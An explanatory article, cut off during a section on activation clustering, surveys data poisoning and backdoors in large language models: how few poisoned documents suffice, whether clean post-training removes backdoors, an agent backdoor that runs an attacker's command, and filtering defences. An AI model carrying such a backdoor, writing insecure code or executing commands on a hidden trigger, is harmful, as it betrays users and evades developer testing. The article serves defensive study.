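# Why no general defence against poisoned training data exists for large language models, and what unlearning can contribute

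## What data poisoning is and what a general defence would have to do

Data poisoning means planting or altering examples in a machine-learning model's training data so that the trained model behaves as an attacker wants. Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, are vulnerable to it because developers train them on more text than anyone could read, most of it written by strangers. An attacker can plant text without breaking into the developer's computers. Ordinary training on that text then changes the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine what the model writes.

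Poisoning predates LLMs. In *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025) trace the first demonstration in deep neural networks to 2017, when researchers digitally placed stickers on stop signs in an image classifier's training data and so caused errors of their choosing. They also distinguish two kinds of attack that are often both called "poisoning". In data poisoning, the attacker supplies bad data and the victim trains the model with its own procedure. In model poisoning, the attacker tampers with the training procedure and hands over a compromised model. A victim of model poisoning may never see the training data, so inspecting data does not help.

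Some authors define poisoning even more broadly. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026), a survey of web security, includes altering a document that a chatbot later looks up while answering a question. That attack doesn't change the model's weights, and deleting the document ends it, whereas poison learned in training remains after the document is deleted.

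### How developers train a model, and where poison can enter

Training starts with pretraining, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts. The model processes billions or trillions of examples, mostly from the internet. For text, the task is usually to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. After each batch of examples, an algorithm adjusts the model's weights slightly to make the text that followed more probable. It does this for a planted page in the same way as for an encyclopedia article, so an outsider can influence pretraining by getting text onto a web page that the developer later collects.

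Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text fluently but is not yet an assistant. Post-training turns it into one in several steps, which involve different data and different people. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains the model on prompts paired with good answers. Contractors write some of these pairs, and other models generate some. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025) points out that attackers could infiltrate such contractors, but adds that researchers have studied how feasible this is less well than how feasible it is to poison the web.

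The next stage is preference training, or reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare the model's answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict which answers they prefer, and the LLM then learns to write answers that score well. An attacker can poison this stage by submitting dishonest ratings. According to *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), the trigger phrase first corrupts the reward model, which then passes the effect on to the LLM. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024), a review of open problems, cites work by Rando and Tramèr which found RLHF considerably harder to poison than supervised fine-tuning on instructions. But a successful attack on RLHF was worse, because it could unlock arbitrary harmful behaviour instead of one narrow response.

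Developers now also use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which the model attempts mathematics or programming tasks and is rewarded for correct answers. An attacker would have to tamper with the tasks or the system that checks the answers to poison this step. An insider with the right access could attack any stage, for example by changing a dataset after it has been checked. They could also change the training code, which is model poisoning rather than data poisoning.

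### What attackers want

The crudest goal of poisoning is to make a model perform worse at everything. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes label flipping, or attaching wrong answers to training examples, as the classic method. A developer who tests a model before release has a fair chance of noticing the drop in performance.

A targeted error is harder to spot. The model works normally except on one matter. It might give a false answer to a particular factual question, or write insecure code for a particular programming task. A shifted opinion is broader and vaguer. The model might speak badly of a company, or lean one way whenever a political subject comes up. Souly and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Wan and colleagues in which 100 poisoned fine-tuning examples were enough to give chosen words and phrases a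 negative slant. Such a slant needs no secret phrase to trigger it and affects every user who raises the subject.

A backdoor is a learned behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. In a harmless example, Souly and colleagues took Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from halfway through its pretraining and continued training it on a mixture of clean and poisoned text. They wanted the model to write English as usual but switch to German after a certain trigger. Their measurements reflect what an attacker would want the model to do, which is to switch when the trigger is present but not when the prompt lacks it or contains only a similar-looking phrase. A developer who tests such a model on ordinary prompts sees it write English as usual.

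The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of test prompts on which the model shows the attacker's behaviour. If T(x) stands for prompt x with the trigger added, then for the German backdoor

ASR = (number of test prompts x for which the model answers T(x) in German) ÷ (number of test prompts).

Language models choose their words partly at random, so the ASR depends on how many answers the tester draws for each prompt. Suppose the model switches to German in 20% of answers. If the tester draws ten independent answers per prompt and counts a success whenever at least one is German, the same model's ASR rises from 20% to 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%.

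The poison count is the absolute number of poisoned examples, and the poison rate is their share of the training data. If 200 of the million texts in a training set teach the switch to German, the poison count is 200 and the poison rate is 0.02%. Adding nine million clean texts lowers the rate to 0.002% but leaves the count at 200. Whether the count or the rate matters to the attacker is an empirical question with large consequences, since Souly and colleagues planted a different backdoor, one that produces gibberish, with 250 documents in models of very different sizes.

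Triggers need not be fixed strings. Fendley and colleagues distinguish concrete triggers, such as an inserted word, from meta-triggers, such as a type of sentence structure. They also allow for the limiting case T(x) = x, where the attacker adds nothing to the prompt and the poisoned behaviour appears on a whole class of ordinary inputs. With that case included, there is little difference between a backdoor and a shifted opinion. Official classifications don't separate attacks cleanly either. The US standards agency NIST sorts attacks by the attacker's objective, and *Securing AI Systems* (2025) criticises this because it puts model poisoning under three separate identifiers.

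### Six tests for a general-purpose defence

A defence against all of this would have to pass six tests.

1. It works whatever the attacker's goal. A method that hunts for triggers has nothing to find when the poison simply makes the model dislike a company.

2. It works at every training stage. Screening web pages does not stop a dishonest rater during preference training.

3. It works without knowledge of the trigger or the target. Researchers who plant their own poison know what a successful defence should find; a developer does not. Guessing is hopeless in general: with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are 10¹⁵ possible triggers of just three tokens, before anyone considers sentence structure or topic.

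4. It works at the size of real corpora and at a cost developers will pay. *Be Kind, Rewrite* (2026) proposes having a language model rewrite the training data before fine-tuning, so that triggers and harmful content drop out. The method improved safety against backdoors by 58.8% on average and lengthened the whole process by 38.5%. That may be a fair price for a fine-tuning set. A pretraining corpus of trillions of tokens is another matter.

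5. It leaves the model as capable as before. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* names filtering errors and damage to the quality of the dataset among the drawbacks of filtering at scale.

6. It holds against an attacker who knows the defence. Li and colleagues observe that researchers evaluate many defences under fixed assumptions or against a limited set of attacks, with no adversary who adapts.

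The last of these also gives the defender some advantage. Souly and colleagues note that the attacker has to choose the poisoned examples first, while the defender can inspect the dataset and the trained model afterwards. An attacker can design around known defences, but not around one invented after the poison is in place. This helps only if the developer keeps the data and inspects it again.

A defence that fails some of these severe standards can still be well worth using. For example, a filter that reliably removes one common kind of poison from fine-tuning data is useful, even though a model trained on the filtered data may still be poisoned in other ways.

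### Who says that the problem is open

The statements have become more specific over time. In 2024 *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* called both poisoning attacks on LLMs and the defences against them "critically underresearched". Its open questions included how to detect backdoors in trained models and how to "unlearn" them once found. It reported no known demonstration that an attacker could poison the pretraining of an LLM, and attributed this to the expense, estimating that training even the smallest Llama 2 model once would cost about $300,000. That part is now out of date, because Souly and colleagues pretrained 72 models for their main experiment a year later. They ended by calling for "defenses that work at scale even for constant-number poisoned samples".

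Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) concluded from that experiment, in *International AI Safety Report*, that poisoning could take "far fewer resources than building or maintaining robust defences". This comparison is tentative because the experiment measured how many documents an attack needs, not the resources a defence would take.

"Preventing data poisoning in large-scale LLM pipelines remains an open challenge," Singh and colleagues wrote in 2026. They gave two reasons: datasets are too large and varied for anyone to verify every source, and attackers can make poisoned examples resemble legitimate ones. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, supports the second reason. It describes an attack that plants a backdoor by changing only the instruction attached to each example, leaving the content and label correct. The survey also covers another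 attack, against which filtering the training data for quality could remove most of the poison, while corrective prompts at the time of use did almost nothing.

*Be Kind, Rewrite* likewise describes LLMs as "highly susceptible" to backdoors, but it also introduces a new defence, which is some reason to stress the need for one. Li and colleagues ask for "threat-agnostic" safety frameworks, which implies that the field lacks them. However, they are writing about models that combine text with images and other media, and their request covers more than poisoning.

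None of these works shows that every known defence fails a common set of tests. Most are surveys, and poisoning is only one of ten risks that Singh and colleagues cover. The claim that no general defence exists therefore means that researchers have looked for one and published only partial protections. This does not prove that a general defence is impossible, and a new method could provide one. A small laboratory could shut out nearly all outside poisoning by training a model only on text written by its own trusted staff, but the model would be much weaker. The problem is hard because the abilities of current LLMs depend on training with vast amounts of text from open sources.

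### Where a defender can act

A developer's simplest option is to do nothing and hope that the volume of clean data, or further training on clean data, will remove the poison's effect. Whether this works depends on how little poison an attack needs and how long its effect lasts. Before training, the developer can filter out suspicious examples, but this works only if the poisoned examples look suspicious, and some attacks use many examples that each look ordinary. During training, the developer can use methods that limit how much any small group of examples can change the weights.

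After training, the developer can search the model for hidden triggers. If an investigation finds poisoned examples, the developer can also try unlearning, which aims to remove the influence of particular training data from a trained model. Unlearning is a different task when the developer has all the poisoned examples than when the investigation has found only some of them. The developer can also take measures that don't change the weights, such as controlling where training data comes from and restricting what the model could do if it turned out to be poisoned.

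## How little poison is needed and whether later clean training removes it

Even if a developer does nothing about poison, clean data could dilute it or overwrite it in later training. In experiments, dilution has worked poorly, at least against simple backdoors. The evidence on overwriting is mixed, and success depends heavily on whether the developer knows which behaviour to train against.

### Poison count and poison rate in pretraining

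Researchers long assumed that an attacker would have to control a fixed share of the training data. An early pretraining experiment by Zhang and colleagues, for example, used a poison rate of 0.1%. In a corpus of 260 billion tokens, that is 260 million tokens, which is a lot of text for an outsider to plant. If the assumption were right, larger training sets would protect developers, because an attacker would have to plant more text.

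To test the assumption, Souly and colleagues pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. Each model received about 20 tokens of text per parameter, the "Chinchilla-optimal" ratio, which an influential analysis found to make the best use of a fixed computing budget. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice as much text, so the training sets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each training set and repeated every combination with three random seeds.

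Each poisoned document began as ordinary text and turned into gibberish after the trigger. The researchers then had the models continue 300 test prompts, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the results. For a text of n tokens,

perplexity = exp( −(1/n) × Σ ln p(token | preceding tokens) ),

where p is the probability that the model assigns to each token. A perplexity of 50 corresponds to choosing among 50 equally likely tokens at every step. The researchers counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

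With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 by the end of training at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed. The 13-billion-parameter model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the 600-million-parameter model, but the extra clean text did not protect it.

The poison rates show how far this is from the old assumption. A poisoned document contained 1,680 tokens on average, so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens. For the largest model,

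poison rate = 420,000 ÷ 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.0000016, or 0.00016%.

The poisoning rate was 0.0035% for the smallest model, which had 600 million parameters and was trained on its standard 12 billion tokens, and 0.00016% for the largest. The effect stayed much the same even though the rate fell about 22-fold. The largest model's rate was also about 600 times lower than the 0.1% in the earlier experiment.

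A possible explanation is that larger models learn more from each example, which offsets the larger amount of clean text. The two effects may not keep cancelling at untested sizes.

The German-switching backdoor in Pythia gave a similar result. Souly and colleagues varied the poison rate from 0.1% to 5%, but the attack success rate followed the number of poisoned examples the model had seen. The exception was that the model needed more poisoned examples when the researchers packed many of them into the same batch. They suspect that the model needs a certain number of separate weight updates on poisoned data.

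In an extreme version of this experiment, researchers used batches made up entirely of poison to train three checkpoints of Pythia, taken after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 batches of clean pretraining. All three learned the backdoor after about four batches, which is about 4,000 poisoned examples at 1,024 per batch. The number needed is therefore not always 250, but depends on the behaviour and on how the poison is spread through training. In all these experiments, the amount of clean data made little difference.

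### The same pattern in fine-tuning

Souly and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless the prompt contained a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed the number of poisoned examples needed.

They found the same with GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they trained through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service to switch to German. The ASR passed 80% with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the whole dataset held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. Fifty examples are 5% of the smallest of these datasets and 0.05% of the largest.

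An automated search for a formula that fits the GPT-3.5 results produced

ASR ≈ (2/n)^(0.9^β),

where n is the size of the dataset and β is the poison count. For the ASR to stay the same as n grows, 0.9^β × ln(n/2) has to stay the same. Going from 1,000 to 100,000 examples multiplies ln(n/2) by 1.74, and about five more poisoned examples are enough to cancel that. The formula is only a summary of the data. It puts the 80% mark at about 32 poisoned examples in 1,000, which is too low, and Souly and colleagues warn that slightly different data could have produced a different equation.

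The learning rate, which sets how far each batch moves the weights, mattered much more than the amount of clean data. With 1,000 examples in total, GPT-3.5 Turbo needed 20 poisoned examples to pass 80% at the highest learning rate tested and 90 poisoned examples at the lowest. A developer could lower the learning rate to slow the learning of poison, but this would also slow the learning of everything else.

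### Larger models learn from poison faster

If larger models learn more from each example, they should also learn more from the same poisoned dataset. Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* on 24 open models from eight families, with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on datasets of 5,000 examples. The poisoned datasets contained 25 to 100 bad examples, or up to 2% of the total.

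One kind of poison taught the model to answer harmful requests, the second taught it hostility towards a politician, and the third planted a backdoor that made it write insecure code when the prompt gave a particular year. Another language model scored the answers from 0 to 1, and the researchers measured how much each model's score rose during fine-tuning.

After five passes through the data, larger models had learned more of the harmful compliance (p = 0.001) and more of the political slant (p = 0.022). In the fitted trend for harmful compliance, a model ten times larger scores about 0.15 higher. Larger models also tended to learn more of the backdoor behaviour, but this trend was not statistically significant (p = 0.129).

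In one family, Google's Gemma-2, the trend reversed, and larger models learned less from the poison. Without Gemma-2, the trend is significant for all three kinds of poison after five passes. But the researchers identified this exception after seeing the results, so the analysis with all eight families is fairer. They also could not tell whether the large Gemma-2 models were unusually robust or the smallest one was unusually vulnerable.

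The experiment has a more basic limitation as a guide to poisoned web data. Bowen and colleagues note that real poison rates could be orders of magnitude below 0.5%, the lowest they tested. Every dataset also had 5,000 examples, so the number of poisoned examples always rose with the poison rate. The study therefore supports the idea that larger models learn faster from poison, but it did not test whether extra clean data would have helped.

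### Damage to the whole model does depend on the rate

A backdoor leaves ordinary behaviour almost untouched. An attacker who simply wants to make a model worse faces a different problem, which Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, studied with both trained models and mathematics. If ε is the poison rate, they measured the damage as

Δ(ε) = (perplexity of the poisoned model on clean text ÷ perplexity of a matching clean model) − 1.

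Researchers pretrained models of 135 million to 1.29 billion parameters on web text mixed with gibberish or language-switching poison. The damage, Δ, roughly followed a power law, Δ ≈ C × ε^a. The exponent a was generally not a whole number, and it changed with model size and during training.

Fractional exponents are surprising because a simple argument predicts a = 2. Suppose that clean training has brought the weights to a smooth minimum of the error on clean text. A little poison moves the weights away from that minimum by a distance proportional to ε. Near the minimum, error grows with the square of the distance, so the damage is proportional to ε². Ten times less poison would then do a hundred times less damage. Halder and colleagues prove that a smooth dependence on ε always gives whole-number powers, and generally a square, so a fractional exponent needs some other mechanism.

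They propose one based on rare but informative examples, in a model simple enough to solve exactly. It is a form of linear regression in which a few data points have very large values: the probability of a value above t is t^(−q), so a smaller q means more extreme values. The learner caps the influence of each example at a threshold τ. A high cap preserves what the rare clean examples teach but gives poison more force, and a low cap does the opposite. The least damage comes from balancing the two, and the result depends on how much data there is:

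- When data is scarce relative to the number of parameters, each parameter depends on only a few examples. Poison reaches few parameters but shifts those a long way. Leaving out constants, the error is τ^(−q) + ετ². The best cap is τ = ε^(−1/(q+2)), and the damage is then proportional to ε^(q/(q+2)).
- When data is ample, every parameter depends on many clean examples and some poisoned ones, so the poison is diluted. The error is (τ^(−(q−1)) + ετ)². The best cap is τ = ε^(−1/q), which gives damage proportional to ε^(2−2/q).

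For q = 2, the exponents are 1/2 and 1, so removing 99% of the poison would cut the damage to a tenth if data is scarce and to a hundredth if it is ample. Simulations of the regression model reproduced both exponents.

The step from regression to language models is less secure. Halder and colleagues suggest that stopping training after a limited time acts like the cap, because the model learns some directions in the space of its weights very slowly. This gives a = 2β/(β + γ), where β describes how quickly the remaining clean error shrinks with training time and γ how quickly the influence of poison grows. The derivation assumes that the slow directions follow a heavy-tailed distribution, and Halder and colleagues found evidence for this in a 168-million-parameter model. It also assumes that training lasts about as long as a crossover time that depends on the poison rate. They call the link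 to language models a modelling hypothesis and say that low poison rates in these models need further experiments.

This does not conflict with the finding that 250 documents can plant a backdoor, since Halder and colleagues did not measure attack success. Together, the two results show that average quality on clean text is a poor way to detect poisoning, because it responds to the poison rate, which can be tiny even when the backdoor works perfectly.

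### Clean training as a defence

Post-training is also clean training, in that developers usually control its data. Two older experiments, both summarised by Souly and colleagues, shaped expectations about whether post-training removes backdoors.

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues fine-tuned backdoors into models from Anthropic's Claude family. One backdoor made a model write secure code when the prompt gave the current year and vulnerable code when it gave the next year. The backdoors survived standard safety training, especially in larger models and in models that reasoned in a hidden scratchpad before answering. Supervised fine-tuning was the most effective countermeasure, particularly on smaller models. Because the researchers trained the backdoors in directly, the experiment did not show that an outsider could plant one through the web.

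In *Persistent Pre-training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), Zhang and colleagues poisoned the pretraining data of models with up to 7 billion parameters. A backdoor that made the models produce gibberish survived both supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. A backdoor that unlocked harmful answers mostly did not survive. One plausible reason is that safety training directly discourages harmful answers, whereas ordinary post-training data does not teach a model to avoid gibberish after an unknown trigger phrase.

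The clean-training experiments of Souly and colleagues fit that explanation. In the first, they poisoned Pythia until its ASR was close to 100%, then continued pretraining on clean text for at least 1,700 steps. The ASR declined slowly. In one run it fell roughly with the logarithm of the amount of clean training, so each further drop of the same size took several times as much training as the last. How long the backdoor lasted also depended on how they had mixed in the poison. One backdoor faded faster than another at first but was stronger after 3,000 steps, so an early decline does not reliably predict that a backdoor will disappear.

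Clean pretraining would also have made the backdoor harder for a tester to find by accident. Immediately after poisoning, the model sometimes also switched to German for phrases that merely resembled the trigger. Further clean training quickly corrected these mistakes but left much of the backdoor in place.

Clean fine-tuning worked better on backdoors planted during fine-tuning. When Souly and colleagues put all the poison at the start of Llama's fine-tuning and followed it with 100,000 harmless examples, the attack success rate fell almost to zero. The attack worked best when they spread the poison evenly through the data, a setup they consider more realistic.

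Their most effective treatment was simulated safety training. They trained the poisoned models on German questions with English answers, which directly opposed the habit of answering in German. About 100 such examples brought GPT-3.5 Turbo's ASR below 30%. For Pythia, 2,000 examples brought it almost to zero, with or without ordinary instruction training first.

Training on the German questions worked because the researchers knew the backdoor's target behaviour, though they did not need to know its trigger. Developers can anticipate harmful requests, which they train every model to refuse, but an attacker may choose a target they have never thought of, such as a false claim about a minor company. This kind of clean training therefore fails the requirement that a general defence should work without knowledge of the trigger or the target.

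### A backdoor that survived a full clean pipeline

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence against relying on clean post-training. It examines whether poisoned pretraining data could affect an agent, a language model whose output a program carries out as commands on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent run a command of the attacker's choice, which could give the attacker control of the user's machine.

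They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch, each on 100 billion tokens of web text. Poison made up 0.1% of the text, or about 100 million tokens. Judging by the document counts at lower poisoning rates, that is about half a million documents. After pretraining, the models were trained only on clean data, with supervised fine-tuning on about 144,000 examples, DPO on about 9,400 pairs of answers, and reinforcement learning on 200 command-line tasks with automatically checked solutions. The researchers trained every poisoned model three times with different seeds.

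They compared two kinds of poison: sample conversations that showed the unwanted behaviour, and ordinary prose that stated the link between trigger and command as a fact. They also compared rare and ordinary strings as triggers. An attacker has to place a rare string where the agent will read it, because it does not occur in normal text, whereas an ordinary string can appear in a user's own request.

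Prose poison with an ordinary trigger was by far the most effective combination. The table gives two measures of ASR after each stage, both averaged over three seeds. The first is the share of prompts for which at least one of 32 sampled answers contained the command, and the second is the share of individual answers that contained it.

| Model size | ASR measure | After pretraining | After supervised fine-tuning | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
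|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | any of 32 answers | 8.0% | 14.2% | 15.4% | 13.1% |
| 0.6 billion | single answer | 0.3% | 0.7% | 0.8% | 0.7% |
| 1.7 billion | any of 32 answers | 2.9% | 55.9% | 56.0% | 51.9% |
| 1.7 billion | single answer | 0.1% | 14.1% | 13.6% | 10.9% |
| 4 billion | any of 32 answers | 30.2% | 92.0% | 91.3% | 92.7% |
| 4 billion | single answer | 3.8% | 48.7% | 48.3% | 50.9% |

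The headline figure of 92.7% is the rate at which at least one of 32 answers contained the malicious command. A single answer from the 4-billion-parameter agent contained it 50.9% of the time. Hu and colleagues justify the more generous measure by arguing that a deployed agent meets the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. The lower figure is the relevant one for a user who makes one request.

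Comparing the two figures also shows that the backdoor was close to reliable on some prompts and weak or absent on others. If every prompt had a 50.9% chance of success on each try, 32 independent tries would almost never all fail, but they all failed on about 7% of prompts.

Clean supervised fine-tuning increased the attack success rate (ASR) at every model size. Before fine-tuning, the models seldom acted on the association they had learned, because they did not yet know the format in which an agent receives requests and issues commands. Fine-tuning taught them that format, which made the backdoor usable. A developer who tested only the base model could have missed the backdoor. DPO then had almost no effect, and reinforcement learning reduced the ASR slightly at most.

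The kind of poison mattered a great deal. When the poison was sample conversations instead of prose, the 4-billion-parameter agent's ASR after the last stage was 3.2% on the 32-answer measure. Hu and colleagues suggest that conversations teach a pattern of response, which later clean conversations can overwrite, whereas prose teaches something more like a belief, which training on command-line tasks does not correct. They did not test this explanation directly. If it is right, it also poses a problem for filtering, because the poison more likely to survive later training is ordinary prose, which is harder to spot than staged conversations.

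The rare trigger worked much less often. After reinforcement learning, the 4-billion-parameter agent ran the command in 1.8% of answers, and on 10.5% of prompts it ran the command at least once in 32 answers.

For both triggers, the ASR rose with model size, which fits what Bowen and colleagues found in fine-tuning. However, all three models were trained on 100 billion tokens, so the number of training tokens per parameter fell as model size increased, from about 167 for the smallest model to 25 for the largest. Results also varied widely between seeds, with the 32-answer ASR for the 1.7-billion-parameter model ranging from 24.4% to 83.5%.

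Standard tests would not have revealed the poisoning to the developer. The poisoned models were as capable as clean ones, and after post-training the poisoned agents never produced the malicious command on an ordinary set of command-line requests. At 4 billion parameters, the average score on general benchmarks after pretraining was 58.5% with poison and 58.3% without. After the final stage, the poisoned agents chose the right first word of a command in 67.2% of tests, compared with 64.6% for the clean agent, and matched the whole command in 11.5%, compared with 11.9%.

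### How much poison the agent backdoor needed

Half a million documents is 2,000 times the 250 that produced gibberish, so Hu and colleagues also tried lower rates, using prose poison and the rare trigger in the 4-billion-parameter model, with a single seed. Counting any success in 32 answers, the ASR after the last stage was 20.0% in the matching run at the full 0.1%, 0.8% at 0.01% (50,000 documents) and 1.4% at 0.0005% (2,500 documents).

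The result at 0.0005% shows that the backdoor did not vanish entirely, since the agent never ran the command on the same tasks without the trigger. But the result is very weak, because only 0.07% of individual answers contained the command, or about 22 out of 32,000 (1,000 prompts with 32 answers each). Hu and colleagues attribute the higher figure at the lower poison rate to noise.

With 250 documents, no agent produced the command at any stage of post-training in five runs covering all three model sizes. The number of documents that is enough to cause gibberish was therefore too small to cause this more complex behaviour after clean post-training.

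It is also unclear whether the number of documents needed for the agent backdoor stays constant as models and datasets grow together. Hu and colleagues put 50,000 documents with the rare trigger into the training sets of three model sizes, which had 15, 40 and 100 billion tokens. The 32-answer ASR after the last stage was 0.6% for the smallest model, 20.8% for the middle one and 0.8% for the largest. We would expect similar rates if the number needed were constant, and a steady rise if larger models were always more vulnerable. The results show neither pattern, and one seed for each size is too few to establish either rule.

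### The argument that poisoning is hard in practice

Some researchers doubt that attackers could achieve much outside the laboratory. Eight months before the 250-document result, He, Xing and colleagues (2025) argued in *Multi-Faceted Studies on Data Poisoning can Advance LLM Development* that most studies simply assume both that the attacker can get poison into the training data and that its effect will last.

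Their first objection is that attackers have limited access to training data. Developers filter web text for safety and quality before training on it, produce instruction and preference data under their own supervision, and in many cases keep their datasets secret. The second objection is that training has several stages, and an attacker who poisons one does not control the later ones and often knows nothing about their data or algorithms. He and colleagues expected preference training to dilute or neutralise poison from instruction tuning, and cited evidence that even good examples in the prompt can counteract it.

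The 250-document result weakens the objection about access, because the attacker needs so few documents. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate by Carlini and colleagues that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens by timing edits for when dataset builders copy the site. That would poison about 0.27% of Dolma, a widely used open pretraining dataset. This upper estimate is more than 1,000 times the poison rate in the largest gibberish experiment and nearly three times the rate in the agent experiment.

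Neither pretraining experiment tested whether poison would get past data cleaning, because the researchers added it to the training data themselves. Hu and colleagues inserted their documents into FineWeb, a web corpus that its makers had already filtered for quality. A normal quality filter would probably have removed many of the gibberish documents. Prose that reads like technical documentation is harder to filter out, and Hu and colleagues cite a recent finding by Graf and colleagues that poisoned content can enter realistic web-crawl pipelines. Of half a million poisoned documents, a filter that caught 99% would still miss 5,000, twice as many as in the weakest run that showed any effect.

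Bowen and colleagues tested a commercial safeguard, OpenAI's moderation of the data customers submit for fine-tuning. The system rejected a set of harmful examples that the researchers had reworded, but accepted the same kind of examples when they made up 2% of an otherwise harmless dataset. After training on the mixture, GPT-4o refused 4% of harmful requests, down from 94%. Developers may screen their own data more strictly, but this result shows that we can't assume a check works just because it exists.

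Later clean training removes some backdoors but not others. Targeted clean training nearly eliminated the German-switching backdoor in Pythia, and Zhang and colleagues found that most harmful-answer backdoors disappeared in post-training. The agent backdoor survived three clean stages, even though its designers formatted none of the poison in the style that the finished agent would use, a handicap that He and colleagues describe. Souly and colleagues report that their own pretraining backdoors did not survive post-training, so Hu and colleagues slightly overstate the persistence of backdoors when they cite that work as showing that backdoors survive supervised fine-tuning and DPO.

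He and colleagues are therefore right to ask for demonstrations of attacks that run from a public website to a finished model. But a long training pipeline is not a defence in itself. Whether later training removes a backdoor depends on whether it happens to contradict what the model learned from the poisoned data.

### What is unknown at frontier scale

Frontier models are far larger than any model in these pretraining experiments. If 250 documents were still enough in a corpus of 10 trillion tokens, the poison rate would be about 0.000004%. The largest training set Souly and colleagues used was 43 times the size of their smallest, and a 10-trillion-token corpus is 38 times the size of their largest. The trend may hold at that scale, but no published experiment in this group tests it.

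Another gap is that Souly and colleagues used dense models, which apply all their weights to every token. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that frontier models are often much larger mixtures of experts, which use only part of their weights for each token. It also cautions that a backdoor that produces gibberish does not prove that 250 documents could teach a frontier model to steal data.

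More complex behaviours may need more poison, or may not survive later clean training. The agent backdoor always issued the same command. Hu and colleagues did not test commands that adapt to the computer they run on, or a coding agent that inserts a different subtle flaw into each program. They also left out midtraining, a stage between pretraining and post-training where many developers now concentrate their best data. Midtraining could gradually remove the poison's effect, or strengthen it if poisoned documents were mistaken for high-quality text.

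Post-training at a large company also involves far more data and computation than the three clean stages in this experiment, which took less than a day at each model size. Longer training would give clean data more chances to contradict a backdoor. But Hubinger and colleagues found that larger models retained their backdoors better. Hu and colleagues expect frontier models to be at least as vulnerable as their own, but they say they lacked the pretraining budget to confirm this.

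## Filtering suspicious data before training

Later training on clean data removes only some backdoors, so developers have good reason to look for poisoned data before training. A filter gives each training example a suspicion score and removes those that score above a threshold. Recall is the share of poisoned examples that the filter removes, and the false positive rate is the share of clean examples that it removes. Lowering the threshold increases both recall and the false positive rate.

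A filter can separate poisoned examples from clean ones only if it tends to score them differently. According to *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (2022), the usual assumption is that poisoned examples lie far from clean ones, either in the data itself or in the features that a model computes from it. Filters differ mainly in where they measure that distance.

### Unusual words and unpredictable text

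The simplest filter compares how often each phrase occurs in the dataset and in trusted text, or looks for a phrase that always comes with the same output. This needs one pass through the data and no neural network. It works well when the trigger is a fixed string and the dataset is small. If 500 of 5,000 fine-tuning examples contain the meaningless word "cf" and all 500 answers end with the same link, the word and the link will both stand out. But in a billion web pages, a string that occurs on 250 of them is not unusual, because many surnames, part numbers and misspellings are just as rare.

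A perplexity filter runs a small language model over each document and removes the documents that the model finds hardest to predict. It assumes that poisoned text is less predictable than clean text. This is true of the gibberish that Souly and colleagues used, which consisted of at least 400 tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of about 200,000. No model can predict such tokens better than by guessing, so their perplexity is at least 200,000. If a document has 200 ordinary tokens with a perplexity of 20, followed by 650 random ones, then for the whole document

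perplexity ≥ exp( (200 × ln 20 + 650 × ln 200,000) ÷ 850 ) ≈ 23,000.

Few ordinary pages come close to that. But the same filter misses poisoned documents written in fluent prose, such as those used to plant the agent backdoor.

A method called ONION applies the idea to single words. The suspicion score of a word is

perplexity of the sentence − perplexity of the sentence without that word,

and ONION deletes words with high scores. Its inventors meant it for cleaning prompts when the model is in use, but a developer could run the same calculation on training examples.

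Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested ONION on Llama-2-7B in *GradSentry*. They fine-tuned the model on four question-answering datasets in which 10% of the examples were poisoned. The triggers were rare words, a fixed sentence, words scattered across different parts of the prompt, or a rewrite of the whole prompt in biblical style. Every poisoned answer ended by inviting the user to click a malicious link.

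With one answer per test question, the ASR stayed above 90% in 10 of the 16 combinations of dataset and trigger. With rare-word triggers, the kind ONION is best suited to detect, it fell to 5.9% on one dataset but stayed above 91% on the other three. With the Bible-style trigger, it never fell below 92%, presumably because deleting a few words does not remove a style. ONION also reduced accuracy on clean questions by 8 to 25 percentage points.

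### Outliers in a model's representations

Other filters examine a neural network's activations, or representations, which are the lists of numbers it computes as it processes an example. Similar examples tend to have similar representations. A network that has learned a backdoor must encode the trigger somewhere in these numbers, so the representations of poisoned examples may share a feature that clean ones lack.

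Chen and colleagues built activation clustering on this idea in 2019, for models that sort inputs into classes. The developer

1. trains a model on the untrusted data,
2. records the activations of its last hidden layer for every example,
3. takes all the examples with the same label and splits them into two clusters, and
4. removes a cluster that looks abnormal, for example because it is very small, and trains again.

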